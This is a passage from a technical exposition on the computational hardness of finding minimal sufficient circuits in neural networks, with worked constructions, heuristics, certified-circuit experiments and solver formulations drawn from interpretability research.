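A similar result for circuits does not follow from the clique network, because a larger circuit no longer has to contain a clique. Any m = k(k−1)/2 edge neurons, kept with their endpoints, form a sufficient circuit of at most 3m + 2 neurons. For k = 10, that is at most 137 neurons, compared with 57 for a circuit built from a clique, and finding them takes no search. The more compact network has the same problem. Its smallest circuit has 2k + 2 neurons when the graph has a clique, but any 2k − 1 vertices, kept in both layers, give a sufficient circuit of 4k neurons.

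Adolfi and colleagues use their Vertex Cover network to argue that no polynomial-time algorithm can find circuits arbitrarily close to the minimum size unless P = NP. Their proof has the gap described earlier. Even if repaired, it would rule out only approximation factors below 2, because the whole network has less than twice as many neurons as its smallest circuit.

A different network, derived here, gives a much stronger result. Its negative weights let extra vertices switch a circuit off. All its hidden neurons have bias 0, and M is a number to be chosen later.

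- **Input.** One neuron, set to 1.
- **First hidden layer.** One neuron sᵥ for each vertex v, and one feeder neuron. Each receives the input with weight 1.
- **Second hidden layer.** One neuron tᵥ for each vertex v, which receives sᵥ with weight 1 and the first-layer neuron of every other vertex *not* adjacent to v with weight −1. There are also kM padding neurons, which receive the feeder with weight 1.
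- **Output.** One neuron with bias −(kM − 1), which receives each tᵥ with weight M and each padding neuron with weight 1.

A neuron tᵥ outputs 1 only if the circuit keeps sᵥ and drops the first-layer neuron of every other vertex not adjacent to v. The vertices whose t neurons are active therefore form a clique. If A of the t neurons and P padding neurons are active, the output is 1 exactly when M · A + P is at least kM.

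The whole network outputs 1 because it has kM padding neurons. If the graph has a clique of k vertices, the s and t neurons of those vertices are enough, and the circuit has 2k + 2 neurons. If the graph has no such clique, A is at most k − 1, so every sufficient circuit needs at least M padding neurons.

For the four-vertex graph with edges 12, 13, 23 and 34, k = 3 and M = 100, some of the circuits are:

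| Vertices kept in both layers | Padding neurons kept | Active t neurons | Circuit size | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 300 | 1 | 311 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| 1, 2 | 100 | 2 | 107 | 1 |

Without edge 12, the graph has no clique of three vertices, and the smallest sufficient circuit grows from eight neurons to 107.

Suppose a fixed-parameter algorithm always found a sufficient circuit of at most F(u) neurons, where u is the size of the smallest one and F is a computable function. If we set M = F(2k + 2), the algorithm returns a circuit of at most M neurons exactly when the graph has a clique of k vertices. Since M depends only on k, this would make Clique fixed-parameter tractable. So unless FPT = W[1], no such algorithm exists for any computable F.

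The network and all its circuits output 0 on input 0, so the result also holds for global circuits. If M is instead a large power of the number of vertices, the same argument shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm comes within a factor of N^(1 − ε) of the minimum, where N is the number of neurons.

The construction also settles the question about small k for baseline sufficiency. We turn the s neurons and the padding neurons into input features that are 1 in the example and 0 in the baseline. The smallest sufficient subset then has k features if the graph has a clique of k vertices, and at least M otherwise.

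### Dropping features one at a time

A subset-minimal input subset is easier to find. We start with all n features and try to drop each one in turn, leaving it out if the remaining features are still sufficient. One pass is enough because adding features never destroys sufficiency, so a feature that was needed when more features were present is still needed after some of them are dropped. The search makes n checks, each of which takes one run of the network if it is monotone, or one call to a SAT solver in general.

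The search takes fewer checks if the subset it finds is small. We list the features in any order and use binary search to find the shortest initial part of the list that is sufficient. The last feature in that part is necessary, so we keep it and discard everything after it. We then find the shortest initial part of the remaining list that is sufficient together with the kept features, and repeat until the kept features are sufficient on their own. Each round adds one feature. With 1,000 features and a final subset of ten, this takes at most 111 checks instead of 1,000.

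But the final subset may be far larger than the minimum. One example is the compact dominating-set network for a star, a graph whose only edges join a central vertex to 999 others. The central vertex's feature is sufficient alone, but if the search drops that feature first, it must keep the other 999, and that subset is also subset-minimal. A better order would avoid this, but the theorem of Karthik and his co-authors implies that no rule computable in fixed-parameter time can always choose an order that keeps the subset below F(k) features.

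### Circuits that break and then recover

Dropping neurons one at a time is less reliable, because removing a neuron can break a circuit and removing a second one can repair it. A small network that tests whether two neurons agree, constructed here, is an example. Its input x is 1:

- a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(x)
- p = ReLU(a − b), q = ReLU(b − a)
- output = 1 if 1 − p − q > 0, and 0 otherwise

| Neurons removed | p | q | Sum at the output neuron | Output |
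|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a and b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A search that tries to remove a, b, p and q in that order keeps a and b, then removes p and q. Once p and q are gone, a and b no longer affect the output, but the search has already passed them. A second pass would remove both. Hadad and colleagues describe an algorithm that repeats such passes until no single component can be removed. It takes on the order of |G|² checks for a network with |G| components.

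Repeated passes can still get stuck. The next network, also constructed here, has seven neurons and again takes the input x = 1:

- a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(x), c = ReLU(x)
- p = ReLU(2a + 2b − 2), q = ReLU(3c − a − b)
- output = 1 if p + q − 2 > 0, and 0 otherwise

| Neurons removed | p | q | Sum at the output neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a (or b) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
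| c | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| p | – | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| q | 2 | – | 0 | 0 |
| a and b | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| a, b and p | – | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The search cannot remove any single hidden neuron, so it stops immediately with all seven neurons. But c and q, together with the input and output neurons, form a sufficient circuit of four neurons.

This cannot happen to a local circuit in a network with one hidden layer and one output neuron, because each hidden neuron adds a fixed amount to the final sum, whichever other hidden neurons the circuit keeps. We can find a minimum circuit for the output 1 by adding neurons in order of their contributions, largest first, until the sum is above zero. The clique network has two hidden layers, the fewest that a hard case with one output neuron can have.

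A small circuit is easier to reduce once someone has found it. A circuit of u neurons has 2^u subsets, and running each subset once reveals the smallest local circuit inside it. For u = 20, this takes about a million runs. The result may still be larger than the smallest circuit elsewhere in the network.

With a limit of u neurons, finding a subset-minimal circuit is as hard as before, because every sufficient circuit contains a subset-minimal one. Adolfi and colleagues leave these related problems partly or wholly open:

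| Problem | Local circuits | Global circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Find any subset-minimal circuit, with no size limit | open | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| The same, with the twelve parameters | open | open |
| Approximate the smallest subset-minimal circuit | open | open |

The padding network result applies to the last row. A minimum circuit is subset-minimal, so an algorithm that approximated the smallest subset-minimal circuit would also approximate the minimum circuit. The first row remains open for local circuits. Nobody has shown that a polynomial-time algorithm can always find a subset-minimal one, or that finding one is hard.

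### One neuron that matters

Quasi-minimality is a weaker goal, since it requires only one known neuron whose removal breaks the circuit. Adolfi and colleagues show that it is easy to reach. Their algorithm orders the neurons, for instance by a gradient-based score, and considers the circuits that remain after removing the first j of them. The full network (j = 0) gives the right output, and the circuit at the other end gives the wrong one. Somewhere between them, there must be a sufficient circuit that becomes insufficient when the next neuron is removed, and binary search finds such a circuit.

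In the ten-neuron clique network for the four-vertex graph, the output is 1 if at least three edge neurons are active. Suppose the order of removal is edges 34, 12, 13 and 23, then vertices 1, 2, 3 and 4. The search starts between j = 0 and j = 8:

| j | Edge neurons left | Sum at the output neuron | Output | Next search between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | none | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 | 0 and 4 |
| 2 | 13, 23 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 | 0 and 2 |
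| 1 | 12, 13, 23 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 | 1 and 2 |

The algorithm returns the nine-neuron circuit for j = 1 and identifies edge neuron 12 as the one whose removal breaks it. The neuron for vertex 4 stays in the circuit even though it no longer affects anything.

The published proof assumes that the last circuit in the sequence gives the wrong output because it has no neurons left. But if the input and output neurons must stay, as they do in the definition of a sufficient circuit, the last circuit can still give the right output. For example, the agreement network still outputs 1 without any hidden neurons. Testing the last circuit first fixes this, although the paper does not include that step. If that circuit gives the right output, it is already a minimum circuit.

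The number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, but the guarantee sets no useful limit on circuit size. In the earlier clique network of 21,002 neurons, the smallest sufficient circuit has 57 neurons if the graph has a clique of ten vertices. The binary search takes about 15 runs. If the edge neurons come first in the removal order, the search stops with 45 of them and all 1,000 vertex neurons, in a circuit of 1,047 neurons. If the vertex neurons come first, the search stops before removing any edge neurons, so the circuit has more than 20,000 neurons.

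The weaker goal occasionally leads to a smaller circuit. In the seven-neuron network, where removing neurons one at a time does not shrink the circuit, a search using the order a, b, p, q, c tests j = 2, 3 and 4. The first two circuits output 1 and the third outputs 0, so the search returns the minimum circuit of four neurons, with q as the necessary neuron. It succeeds because it never tests the circuit that lacks only a.

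Repeating the binary search builds up an input subset in which every feature is necessary, but it is not guaranteed to produce a circuit in which every neuron is necessary, because a neuron that was necessary in one circuit may be unnecessary in a smaller one. Adolfi and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm for a quasi-minimal version of patching, but they leave the global versions of both problems open.

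## What do worst-case results say about circuit discovery on trained networks?

The hardness theorems rule out a method that finds small circuits quickly in every network, but some method may still work well on the networks people train. To apply the theorems to practice, we need to know how large the circuits in trained networks are and whether those networks resemble the ones in the proofs.

### How small are real circuits?

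The best-known circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how OpenAI's GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information between words. There are about 3 × 10^28 ways to choose 26 heads out of 144.

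In 2023, Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm that tests connections one at a time and removes those whose removal changes the behaviour little. It kept 68 of about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small for a different task, which requires comparing two years.

The theorems are about circuits of neurons in MLPs, so they do not directly cover circuits made of heads or connections. The choice of unit also changes the explanation size. Each head in GPT-2 small outputs 64 numbers, so the 26-head circuit has 1,664 units if each number counts as a unit.

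In small vision models, circuits can take up much of the network. Hadad and colleagues searched for circuits that match the full network on three images at once, within a set tolerance. They counted neurons in the digit network and filters (components that scan an image for one pattern) in the others. Their ordinary search, which tests only the three given images, produced these averages:

| Network | Components | Average circuit | Share of network |
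|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet (steering an aircraft on a runway) | 8 | 5.8 | 72% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 34 | 12.6 | 37% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 | 28.9 | 60% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 72 | 16.5 | 23% |

The paper also gives the size of the digit network as 31, but the network's layers of 13, 11 and 10 neurons add up to 34. The reported circuit sizes are for the circuits the search found, so the minimum circuits may be smaller.

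The size also depends on what the circuit has to reproduce. The 12.6 neurons in the digit network keep the score for the correct digit within 2 of the full network's score. Preserving half of that digit's lead over the runner-up takes 5.2 neurons, and keeping all ten scores within 4 of the full network's takes 25.6.

Suppose someone found an algorithm that needed only 2^u runs of the network, which the W[1]-hardness results make unlikely. A circuit of 26 heads would take 67 million runs, or about 19 hours at a thousand runs per second. A circuit of 68 connections would take more than 9,000 years even at a billion runs per second, and a circuit of 200 parts would take 1.6 × 10^60 runs. Fixed-parameter tractability alone would not make discovery practical for circuits with hundreds of parts.

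It would make little difference for the digit network either, because that network has only 2^34 sets of neurons to try. At a billion runs per second, trying them all on one image takes 17 seconds. W[1]-hardness matters most in practice for large networks that contain circuits of at most a few dozen parts.

### Are trained networks easier than the clique network?

One objection to the theorems is that their hard cases are artificial. In the clique network, all active edge neurons contribute equally, so ranking neurons by contribution doesn't show which ones to keep. Training produces unequal weights, so a few components may contribute most of the output, and a ranking may find them.

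Adolfi and colleagues leave this possibility open. They suggest studying learned weights for structure that could separate easy cases from hard ones, but they have not done so. But they point to signs of difficulty in practice. Existing search methods often give conflicting results and often find circuits that do not reproduce the network's behaviour faithfully.

They connect these failures to complexity theory. Conmy's algorithm runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the problems they prove hard. It is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which may include many unnecessary neurons. They think this explains why the method sometimes gives interesting results and sometimes unnecessarily large circuits.

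The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. A polynomial-time algorithm can fail on the clique network and still succeed on every trained network that people give it. The failures also have other possible causes. Replacing the missing neurons' outputs with zeros creates a different problem from replacing them with averages, so the resulting circuits could differ even with perfect search algorithms. In the digit network, changing the requirement alone increased the average circuit size from 5.2 neurons to 25.6.

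A circuit may be unfaithful for reasons other than the difficulty of the search. If a researcher tests a circuit on three images and it fails on a fourth, the test may have covered too few images. Comparing a heuristic's circuits with the true minimum, under the same requirement and on many trained networks, would give better evidence of whether the search is hard.

Adolfi and colleagues also consider redundancy, which could make trained networks easier to search. If many circuits produce the same behaviour, a heuristic is more likely to find one of them, but the circuits are then competing explanations of that behaviour.

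Redundancy would also have to be extreme to help a blind search. Even if a trillion sets of 26 heads worked in GPT-2 small, a randomly chosen set would have about a 1 in 3 × 10^16 chance of being one of them. A successful heuristic must therefore use information from the network to guide its search.

Under standard assumptions, the same paper rules out several kinds of algorithm that may make mistakes, but these results do not answer the objection about trained networks. One result covers polynomial-time algorithms that are wrong in only a small number of cases. The number of possible networks grows exponentially with their size, so an algorithm could be wrong in far more cases than that and still be right for nearly all networks. The other results cover randomized algorithms that must succeed with high probability on *every* network, including the artificial ones.

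### Certifying a circuit on nearby images

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* tests circuits more strictly. Hadad and colleagues feed the same input to the full network and to a copy in which every component outside the circuit outputs zero. The verification software α,β-CROWN then searches a region around the given images for an input on which the two outputs differ by more than the tolerance. If it proves that no such input exists, the circuit is certified for the whole region.

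Their search makes one pass through the full network and removes a component only if the software certifies the circuit that remains. The ordinary search works the same way but tests only the given images. Afterwards, the researchers checked whether its circuits would also have passed certification:

| Network | Ordinary circuits that pass | Ordinary size | Certified size | Time for certified search |
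|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |

The ordinary search took less than a second on average. Its circuits usually failed certification, but the certified circuits were only one to three components larger on average. The percentages leave out the 1% to 5% of cases in which the final check ran out of time. The comparison favours the certified search because the ordinary search used no altered images. Testing a few during the ordinary search would make a stronger baseline and take little extra computation.

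The ordinary circuits' main fault was missing neurons. When each pixel of a digit image could change by up to 0.005, the ordinary circuit on average lacked 2.6 neurons that the certified one contained and included 0.7 that the certified one did not.

Certifying a circuit over a larger region makes it less useful as a summary because it includes more of the network. With pixel changes of up to 0.05, certified circuits contained an average of 28.8 of the digit network's 34 neurons, and none of the ordinary circuits passed certification.

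The search tries to remove each component only once, so its slowness comes from the checks. Dividing the average times by the number of components gives 18 seconds per attempt for the digit network and 41 seconds for the CIFAR-10 network. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verification tools are limited for state-of-the-art models.

### Circuits that borrow the rest of the network

Hadad and colleagues also certify circuits when the components outside the circuit take the values they would have on a nearby image, instead of zero. The circuit itself runs on the original image, and the output must stay within the tolerance for every choice of nearby image.

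Circuits found by replacing missing components with zeros or averages passed this test in 33% to 63% of cases, depending on the network and method. Circuits from the certified search always pass, and they are sometimes smaller. In the digit network they had 17.0 neurons on average, compared with 20.0 for circuits from the search that used zeros. In the CIFAR-10 network, where the tolerance was much tighter, the certified search kept an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters and took 90 minutes.

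A small circuit can be misleading here, because the components outside it still supply information about the image. If the region contains only the original image, those components keep their original values, so even an empty circuit gives the original output. The results for the digit network fit this explanation, with circuits averaging 11.3 neurons when pixels could change by up to 0.005 and 23.2 when the limit was 0.05.

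Another experiment combined both kinds of certification. One of its searches returned an empty circuit, which Hadad and colleagues excluded from their results. A circuit found this way identifies what the network must recompute when the image changes slightly, which may be much less than it needs to recognise the image.

### When does one pass give a subset-minimal circuit?

As with input subsets, one pass finds a subset-minimal circuit if adding components never makes an acceptable circuit unacceptable. Hadad and colleagues call such a requirement monotonic, and they prove that the combined certification is monotonic if two conditions hold. First, the region that supplies values for the missing components must contain the region of inputs being certified. Second, if one input produces certain values in some neurons and another input produces certain values in other neurons, there must be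 a single input that produces both sets of values.

The second condition is very demanding, as the following example, derived here, shows. A network has one input x between 0 and 1, and its output is a number:

- a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(x)
- output = a − b

The network's output is always 0, and a circuit is acceptable if its output differs from that by at most 0.5. Suppose the circuit keeps only the output neuron, and a and b take their values from another input x′. Both then equal x′, so the output is still 0 and the circuit is acceptable. If we add a to the circuit, the output becomes x − x′, which can be as large as 1, so the larger circuit is unacceptable.

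A search that starts with all three neurons cannot remove a or b alone, so it stops immediately, even though the output neuron by itself would be enough. The condition fails because a and b are always equal. Each can be 0.2 or 0.7, but one can never be 0.2 while the other is 0.7.

The condition also fails in any network with two or more hidden layers if some neuron in the second layer varies across the region. The values of the whole first layer determine that neuron's value, so we cannot combine first-layer values from one input with a different second-layer value from another. The digit network has two hidden layers, so the theorem does not guarantee that its circuits are subset-minimal. They may still be subset-minimal, since small differences can fall within the tolerance.

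A stricter requirement avoids the problem. Each missing neuron may vary independently within an interval, and we compute these intervals layer by layer, making each one wide enough for every value the neuron could produce from inputs within their own intervals. Adding a neuron to the circuit then replaces a free choice of value with one value from the same interval, so it cannot create new outputs. The disadvantage is that circuits may have to be larger, because the missing neurons can take combinations of values that never occur together. (This repair is also a derivation.)

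### Proving that a part is unnecessary

Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, studies the related problem of when one can remove an input, such as a sensor or a form field, from a fixed system without changing any of its decisions. This differs from finding a sufficient subset for one example, because the remaining inputs must determine the decision in every case.

Keeping every input is always safe, but proving that even one is unnecessary can be hard. Simas shows that this is coNP-complete when Boolean circuits compute each action's score, even with only two actions. Proving that a single neuron is globally unnecessary is also coNP-hard, by the earlier derivation for the formula network with the extra neuron s.

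An experiment with a digit classifier shows how much the set of test cases matters. The classifier reads an image as 16 blocks, each with one of four values. On 510 distinct held-out images, 11 blocks are enough to reproduce all its predictions. On all 4^16 (about 4.3 billion) possible combinations, 15 are needed. For each of the four additional blocks, Simas gives two inputs that the classifier labels differently, even though they differ only in blocks one might have left out.

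Many of those combinations look nothing like digits, so 15 is the right number only if the system might receive them. Because the classifier has the structure of a decision tree, the check could compare leaves instead of going through all 4.3 billion combinations. Each leaf covers a range of values for every block, and removing a block is unsafe if two leaves with different predictions overlap on all the remaining blocks.

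When every combination of input values is possible, only one smallest set of inputs preserves all the decisions. It contains the inputs that can change a decision on their own, so the only difficulty is identifying them. If some combinations never occur, there may be several such sets. For example, if two inputs always have the same value, and the decision depends on that value, either input can be removed but not both. Simas proves that when some combinations are excluded, finding a set within a size limit is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for systems described by Boolean circuits.

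Hidden neurons are usually in this harder situation, because the network's weights determine which combinations of activations can occur. The neurons a and b in the example above always have the same value, so each carries all the information in the other. Missing combinations also violate the condition in the theorem by Hadad and colleagues. A method that removes neurons one at a time may therefore have to choose between alternatives even if it checks every removal perfectly.

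### Writing the search for an exact solver

The local circuit problem is in NP, so one can translate it into SAT or into an integer program, which is the problem of finding the best whole-number values that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. Adolfi and colleagues suggest using SAT solvers for this reason but do not write out a translation, so the integer program below is derived here.

For each hidden neuron i, let aᵢ be the weighted sum of its inputs plus its bias, and let hᵢ be its output. The variable keepᵢ is 1 if the neuron is in the circuit and 0 otherwise, and onᵢ is 1 if the neuron may be active. M is a number larger than any value that can occur. The constraints are:

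- 0 ≤ hᵢ ≤ M · onᵢ
- onᵢ ≤ keepᵢ
- hᵢ ≤ aᵢ + M · (1 − onᵢ)
- hᵢ ≥ aᵢ − M · (1 − keepᵢ)

If keepᵢ is 0, the first two lines force the neuron's output to be 0, as if the neuron had been deleted. If keepᵢ is 1, the constraints force hᵢ to equal ReLU(aᵢ). One more constraint requires the sum at the output neuron to have the same sign as in the full network, and the solver minimises the total of the keepᵢ. For the ten-neuron clique network from earlier, this gives 16 yes-or-no variables, and the best solution keeps six of the eight hidden neurons, those for vertices 1, 2 and 3 and the three edges among them.

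A SAT translation represents the numbers in binary, adds logic gates for the arithmetic, and uses a counter to limit how many neurons the circuit keeps.

Either translation is compact, but the solver may still take exponential time. Integer-programming solvers usually start by letting the keepᵢ variables be fractions, which gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit. If M is 100, a neuron can output 1 with keepᵢ at 0.01, so the bound may count it as a hundredth of a neuron. M has to be large enough for every possible circuit, and in deep networks with large weights, such a large M can make the initial bound nearly useless.

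For circuits that must agree with the network on many inputs, an exact method can alternate between two solvers. The first finds a minimum circuit that is correct on the inputs listed so far, and the second looks for an input on which that circuit fails. If the second solver finds one, we add it to the list and repeat. If there is none, the circuit is minimum, because no smaller circuit is correct even on the listed inputs. With binary inputs the process must end, though it may take very many rounds. This method (again a derivation) does not require the condition to be monotonic.

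### Minimum circuits in a network of 34 neurons

Hadad and colleagues tried to compute minimum circuits for the digit network, using 50 images one at a time. Their method looks for *blocking sets*, which are sets of neurons whose removal makes the rest of the network fail certification. If the requirement is monotonic, a minimum circuit is a smallest hitting set of all the blocking sets, as with contrastive sets for inputs.

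They searched for blocking sets of up to three neurons, which gives at most 34 + 561 + 5,984 = 6,579 candidates per image. They ran 14 checks in parallel and limited each to 30 seconds. A solver then computed a smallest hitting set for the blocking sets they found. Its size is a lower bound on the size of any acceptable circuit, and if the hitting set also passes certification, it is a minimum circuit.

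The one-pass search never found a circuit smaller than this bound, and in some runs its circuit matched the bound. Some of the hitting sets also passed certification. So on these images, a simple heuristic sometimes seems to find a minimum circuit, which is the kind of evidence that would support the objection about artificial networks.

The lower bound depends on the requirement being monotonic. In the network with output a − b, removing either a or b alone causes a failure, so {a} and {b} are blocking sets and the hitting set contains both neurons. But the output neuron alone meets the requirement, so the supposed lower bound is too high. The monotonicity theorem does not apply to the digit network, so the claim that these circuits are minimum needs a separate check.

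Certifying every possible circuit would settle the matter, but at one second per check it would take about 540 years for each image. If a circuit only has to match the output on a single image, brute force takes the 17 seconds calculated earlier. This network is therefore too small to show whether exact solvers can find minimum circuits in networks where brute force fails.
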